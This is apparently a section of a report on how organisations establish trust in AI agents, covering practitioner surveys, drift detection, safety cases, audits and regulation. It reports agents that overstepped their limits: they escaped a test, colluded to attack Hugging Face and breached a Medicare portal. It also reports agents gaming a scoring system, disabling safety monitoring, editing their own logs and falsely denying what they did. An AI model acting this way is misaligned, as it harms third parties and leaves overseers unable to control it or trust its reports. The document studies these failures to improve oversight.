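*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents already in use or in a pilot. Not everyone answered every question, so some figures have wide margins of error.

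The agents worked within tight limits. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated software outages could read the live system but not change it, and engineers decided what to do with its reports. Another had only the permissions of the person using it. About half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, where a mistake does less damage and an expert is close by.

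People also did most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a model grader, often together with people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. For some tasks, feedback comes very slowly. One team whose agents handled insurance approvals learned of mistakes only when patients faced delays or someone lost money.

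Two of the teams used a method the shop could copy. A model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample matters most for a claim that the system is trustworthy, because it can show how often the system is confident but wrong.

The survey probably makes agents look more successful than they are. The researchers looked for working systems, so abandoned projects are missing, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Even without those biases, the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues present their results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

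Even on that reading, the survey gives a reason for caution about records of use. If an agent has worked for a year without causing serious harm, but stopped every ten steps for approval, its record is evidence about the agent and its supervisor together, so a shop that removes the supervisor can't rely on that record.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents completed tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

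This is rapid improvement on real work, but OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the company estimated both the human time and the success rate. Researchers who know what agents are good at will give them suitable tasks, which raises the success rate, though they may also lower it by trying harder tasks as the agents improve.

The overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers handed over more monitoring work, the overall rate would rise even if the agents got no better.

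The figures are also easy to misread as failure rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of the serving-code tasks. But that 75% would include any task an agent finished after one hint from a researcher, even if the result was useful. A task counted as complete may also contain a mistake that is found only later. Within one company, the completion rate was 79% for training-run checks and 25% for serving code, which is a good reason for the shop not to borrow a success rate from someone else's work.

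### Noticing when performance changes

Once an agent is in use, the organization using it needs to know whether it is getting worse. NIST's AI 800-4 (2026) covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, including whether they still work, their security, and the people who use them. Incomplete detection is a particular difficulty because it delays warning of a problem.

Suppose the agent fails on one request in 1,000, or about three a month, and the supplier's update triples the rate. If the shop detects every failure, it could investigate any month with seven or more failures. This rule would give a false alarm in about 3% of normal months and have a 79% chance of catching the change in its first month.

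If the shop detected only a tenth of the failures, it would see an average of 0.3 a month before the update and 0.9 after. An alarm set at two failures would have about the same false alarm rate, but would catch the change in the first month only 23% of the time. In both cases the agent fails three times as often after the update, but the shop with poor detection would probably go on trusting it for months.

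Model updates cause trouble often enough that one team in the practitioner survey kept old models running alongside new ones, because its prompts and tests depended on how the old models behaved. The shop could similarly send a new version a tenth of its requests at first and check those more closely.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Records of use also include incidents, which are single events serious enough for someone to investigate. The best documented incident involving agents took place in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. It counts as real-world evidence because the agents escaped the test and attacked another company.

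METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI meant to work alone found a way to communicate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

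The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scoring system worked, rather than for answers to steal. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving them. They wanted the information because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

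METR's account is unusually good evidence about an event inside an AI company, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR states that the report discloses any other removal that was important to the conclusions. Some agents had also altered records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent's log is therefore weak evidence if the agent can edit it, so the shop should store its logs where the refund agent can't access them.

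OpenAI took about a week to discover that 700 of its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible. It has since admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. If a leading AI company can miss an attack by its own agents, a clean record at a company with less monitoring is very weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

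Several of the methods described earlier could have given some warning. Zhu and colleagues advise testers to prove that every task is solvable, which would have removed much of the motive to cheat. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. Reading the logs of failed cheating attempts, as CAISI did, might have shown what the agents were inclined to try. Skilled attackers could have tested whether the agents were securely isolated from one another.

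Testing one agent at a time would have missed the most important part, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone. Tests of conduct might also have missed it, because they usually look for models that behave better when they recognise a test, whereas these agents recognised the test and behaved badly to pass it.

The numbers can't be turned into a failure rate. Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but 700 out of, say, 20,000 agents started is 3.5%. Neither figure would predict the next test, because the agents recruited each other, which makes this statistically closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures. The incident is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products misbehave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, and the agents ran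 without the safeguards used in its public products.

### Other cases OpenAI has published

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. The count doesn't show whether agents behaved worse in those months or OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly after the July break-in.

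Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Researchers could test for this in a laboratory by giving an agent an ordinary maintenance job in which switching off a monitor would save time, then rewording the instruction several ways. Comparing the agent's final report with the system's records would expose any false denial.

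In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports that the government didn't hear about the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI could have tested for this behaviour in advance by placing a copy of an outside system within an agent's reach, giving the agent a task that didn't authorise it to enter the copy, and checking whether it did. Strict limits on which computers the agent could contact might have prevented the breach whatever the model did. The delay in telling the government was a failure of people and procedures, so no test of the agent would have revealed it, but a drill could have. In a similar drill, the shop could plant a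 fake data leak and time how long its staff take to notice it and tell the affected customers.

### What incident reports can support

A well-investigated incident proves that a failure is possible and can also show how it happened, which is often more useful than a failure rate. Since July 2026, anyone who runs many agents on shared systems has had a reason to test whether hundreds of them could secretly cooperate, which a tester might previously have dismissed as far-fetched.

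Incident reports can't show how common a failure is, because nobody knows how much the systems were used or how many similar failures went unreported. Comparing companies by their published incidents can even make the one whose systems fail more often look more reliable. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 40 | 200 |
| Share the company detects | 50% | 10% |
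| Share of those it publishes | 90% | 20% |
| Published incidents | 18 | 4 |

Company B has five times as many failures but looks more than four times as safe. Voluntary reporting discourages companies from searching hard for failures and publishing them, because those that do get bad headlines and give their opponents evidence to use in court. METR was aware of this problem during its own investigation, and acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its wording and redactions.

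Voluntary reports also cover some kinds of failure better than others. A company that is attacked may disclose the attack first, as Hugging Face did, but there is no such victim when an agent gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice. Near misses, in which a permission limit or an alert employee prevented the harm, rarely become public, although they can reveal the same weakness.

Mandatory reporting would remove some of these biases if the rule left companies little room for judgment. NHTSA's rule works fairly well because it covers physical contact that causes even minor damage, whoever was at fault. A rule requiring companies to report "serious misbehaviour" by agents would let each company decide what was serious. A better trigger would be an event that software can recognise, such as an agent using a login that nobody had given it or changing the settings of its own monitoring.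 Calculating an incident rate would also require companies to report how many runs their agents completed.

The shop could apply the same idea to refunds by recording every refund that staff later reverse, every refund to a card other than the original, and every attempt the payment tool blocks. It would count these events for each version of the agent, along with the number of requests that version handled. Its random checks of closed requests would show how many failures these records miss.

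## How evidence is turned into a claim of trust

The shop now has several kinds of evidence about its refund agent, and each covers only part of the claim that the agent can be trusted. Engineers in other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted them too.

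A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims that are easier to test. Each sub-claim needs evidence, stated assumptions, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A good case also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or unsupported.

People often present evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Similarly, the shop can't infer a failure rate from 3,000 clean test runs without arguing that the grading was sound and that future requests will resemble those in the test.

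### A safety case for the refund agent

The top claim is the shop's trust claim that at most one request in 1,000 fails, at 95% confidence, with limits on how severe failures can be. The table, whose results are invented, splits the failure rate into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests rarely go wrong | No failures on 3,000 random requests from last year, so a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Future requests will resemble last year's | A new product range |
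| Outages rarely cause failures | No failures in 300 laboratory runs with the payment service down | Real outages resemble simulated ones | An outage that leaves payments half finished |
| The grading is sound | The grader caught 300 of 300 planted errors | Real errors resemble the planted ones | A kind of failure that nobody planted |
| Attackers can't redirect payments | Three experts who knew the design each failed in 40 hours | Fraudsters have no better methods | A newly published attack |
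| The agent behaves as well at work as in tests | No misconduct in replayed conversations, which a model could barely tell from real ones | The agent can't tell them apart either | A newer model that can |
| The results hold with real customers | One failure in 1,500 live requests, all checked by staff | Customers won't change their behaviour | More failures after launch |
| The shop will notice if the agent gets worse | Staff check a random sample of closed requests every month | Staff recognise a wrong refund | Complaints about failures that the checks missed |

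The severity limits aren't in the table because software enforces them. Each payment can be at most $100, and the order lookup returns only the records of the customer whose identity it has checked.

This case doesn't yet support the top claim. The 300 runs without a failure during simulated outages show only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 such requests. If 5% of January's requests arrive during outages, the agent could fail on up to 1.45 of every 1,000 requests, with 0.95 of those failures on ordinary requests and 0.5 on requests during outages.

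The live trial's one failure in 1,500 requests also supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 316. Suppose the agent failed by refunding the same kettle twice to a customer who wrote from two email addresses. The laboratory test could not have revealed this failure because it ran each request separately.

The 95% figure is also doubtful, because the limits for ordinary requests, outages and grading each come from a method that can be wrong 5% of the time. The chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three, the shop would need about 4,100 clean runs on ordinary requests instead of 3,000, and proportionally more for outages and grading. The sub-claims about attacks and conduct have no confidence figure, so the shop's overall confidence depends partly on judgment.

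### Narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it

The shop can collect more evidence or narrow its claim. The harness could pass all requests to staff during outages, so the claim would no longer need to cover outages. The payment tool could reject a second refund for the same item, regardless of the agent's assessment of the customer.

These are design decisions, and Feakins and colleagues think such decisions should make up much of a safety case. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout its development, and testing was only one step. The shop still has to rerun its tests after changing the harness, because an agent might tell the customer that the money is on its way even after the payment has been rejected.

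A spending limit helps where the shop can't estimate a failure rate, as with attacks. If the shop refunds about $3,000 on a normal day, it could set a daily limit of $5,000. It could then claim that a successful attack costs at most $5,000 a day, provided someone reads the payment log every morning.

Human approval can make up for the weak result of the live trial. If the agent fails on up to 1 request in 316, staff who approve every payment must catch more than 68% of its mistakes to bring the rate below 1 in 1,000. The shop could test whether they do by planting 100 wrong refunds in the approval queue. Catching 80 would be enough. The shop should repeat the test, since people who have approved thousands of correct refunds may stop looking closely.

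The narrower claim is that the agent and its approvers together fail at most once in 1,000 requests, outside payment outages. This is less than the shop wanted, because it still has to pay the approvers. A principle in British safety regulation is to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If approval costs 50 cents per refund and the agent alone loses $40 once in 1,000 requests, approval saves at most 4 cents per refund. The shop could then argue for dropping approval, but only after enough live requests to show that the agent's failure rate is that low.

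### Arguing toward a wanted conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. A manager who wants an agent running by Christmas could classify a double refund as customer fraud and leave it out of the count of the agent's failures. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it only justifies a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the work of AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

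Defenders reply that stated defeaters and independent challenge expose this kind of bias. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example with a table of defeaters, some of them still open. Its authors found them by reviewing an earlier case, brainstorming as a group and drafting the new case. They concluded that there were strong grounds for deleting the whole branch of the argument that claimed the AI lacked the ability to do harm. Listing defeaters can therefore change a case, but a list written by the case's own authors covers only the problems they thought of and were willing to write down.

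An outside reviewer can also judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claim. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions to support this kind of review.

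A challenge therefore works best when the challenger can see the underlying evidence and has no stake in the release. Even then, people can act on an argument that the challenge has shown to be weak.

Outsiders also need a claim precise enough to test before they can challenge it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check structured safety cases. This objection to safety cases is strong for catastrophic risks, which nobody yet knows how to measure, but weaker for refunds, because anyone with the shop's records can count wrong payments.

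### The scientific standards now asked for

Evidence in a safety case is only as reliable as the tests that produced it, and government bodies have begun to set standards for those tests. NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide was still a draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

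In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Japan and the EU. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for the companies that develop the models. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

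According to the network's guide, the EU code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the test was meant to measure, rather than a software bug or a leaked answer. It is reproducible if another team can get the same result with the same method.

| | NIST draft | Network's guide | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
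| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a legal benefit |
| Internal validity | Find and fix faults in the test | Also keep tuning data separate from final test data, and check model graders against people | Required |
| External validity | A principle of test design | Match the conditions of use as far as practical | Required |
| Reproducibility | Document settings and share details | Keep full logs, versions and settings | Required |
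| Agents | Covered | Outside the scope, though many practices apply | Harness and tools count as ways to draw out a model's full ability |

A test result can be reproducible even when the agent is inconsistent. Several laboratories could test an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task and all get 90%, although none of them could predict which attempts would fail. A standard that requires only a reproducible average would therefore leave out much of what this report calls reliability.

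In a comment on NIST's draft, the Princeton University team behind the reliability study asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team also asks NIST to add tests of agents' stated confidence, and to have evaluators systematically vary wording and faults and report how severe failures are.

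NIST's approach is reasonable for estimating an average. But the Princeton team is right when the claim is that an agent can work unsupervised, because only repeated runs show whether the agent's failures are predictable.

The network does ask for several runs per item, within the evaluator's budget. The larger gap in its guide is the coverage of agents. The guide says that testing agents raises further questions about reliability, harness design and the isolated environments they run in, and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft. It also excludes attack testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed it would record the model's version, supplier and settings, but would need other guidance on recording what the refund agent's payment tool allows.

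The guide's advice on dividing data also suits ability tests better than reliability tests. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With that split, the shop would need 10,000 to 15,000 requests to keep 3,000 for the final test. But the guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers matter more, so the shop could reasonably keep most of its requests for the final test.

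The EU code pays more attention to configuration. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that testers must draw out a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, for example by adapting its tools and harness. This helps regulators learn the most a model could do in the wrong hands, but the shop needs to know how often its own configuration makes mistakes.

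Agreement between the NIST and network documents isn't independent confirmation, because the network built on NIST's draft. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's preliminary consensus in February also reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, may suit the shop better. It covers agents, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. Comments on the draft closed in October.

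### Levels of audit

Outsiders can check whether a company met such standards only if the company gives them enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. It also gives cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
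|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
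| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for leading models and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought only limited assurance was practical, and that high assurance might be possible in early 2027 with enough investment. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

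How the shop should read a supplier's audit depends on the audit's level. In a limited audit, the auditor accepts most of the supplier's statements without checking them. In a moderate audit, the auditor repeats some of the supplier's tests and checks that the model examined is the one customers receive. Neither audit would cover the shop's own harness.

The EU code also requires independent external evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance, which is a weak test. Epoch AI found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely on real work.

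### METR's assessment at Anthropic

One of the deepest outside assessments so far took place at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment resembled a moderate audit in length and access, but it examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

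In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, however, and METR reports that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

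Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

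These reasons for redaction are serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't judge which redactions were necessary. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

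The redactions still kept a great deal from outside readers. The main public evidence is a benchmark index, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only those numbers could reasonably infer a smaller speed-up than METR does. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert's reading would be most useful.

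Cotra, who works at METR, argues that readers should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should see enough evidence to judge the rest for themselves. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to the public. This would at least let someone outside the company and its evaluator check the reasoning.

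METR's access to Anthropic's private figures still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2.

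### Staged release and retesting

Even a well-checked safety case rests on assumptions about real use, so a careful company tests those assumptions gradually. An agent with more freedom to act should also have to meet a higher standard of reliability. The Princeton University comment cites aviation, where systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and those targets depend on the consequences of failure. The shop could use a plan like this one.

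| What the agent may do | Failure rate to show first | Checked requests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for staff to approve | Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Pay up to $20 alone | Below 1 in 300 | 900 |
| Pay up to $100 alone | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The first 300 requests can come from the laboratory, but the rest should be live requests that staff check, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. At 3,000 requests a month, the agent would need about a month of fully checked work without an error before it could pay $100 without approval, so monthly model updates would prevent it from ever reaching that point. The shop should ask the supplier to keep each version available for longer, or accept more human approval.

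Any change to the model, harness or tools can undermine the safety case. A new model requires repeating all the tests. A new tool requires fresh attack tests and a check of what the tool permits, while a new refund policy also requires a new answer key. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that its findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. The shop could build this into the payment tool, which would require approval for any payment if the version of the model or harness differed from the one in the safety case.

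OpenAI has introduced a staged process for its own models, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The process uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release. Reviewing models before internal use is important because unreleased models can do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But that attack happened during a research test, so a review before staff use would have come too late to prevent it. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin with the first development decisions and continue until the system is retired.

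### Enforcement in the European Union

European regulators can now act if they find a developer's evidence inadequate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). These powers apply to model providers, so they give the shop no assurance about its own configuration.

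It is disputed whether the Commission's powers extend to internal testing. After agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems, the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing.

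There is good reason for an exemption, because developers need to study dangerous behaviour before release and heavy regulation could discourage them from doing so. That reasoning is much weaker when a test reaches other people's computers, because outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Reuters carried a Bloomberg report on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.
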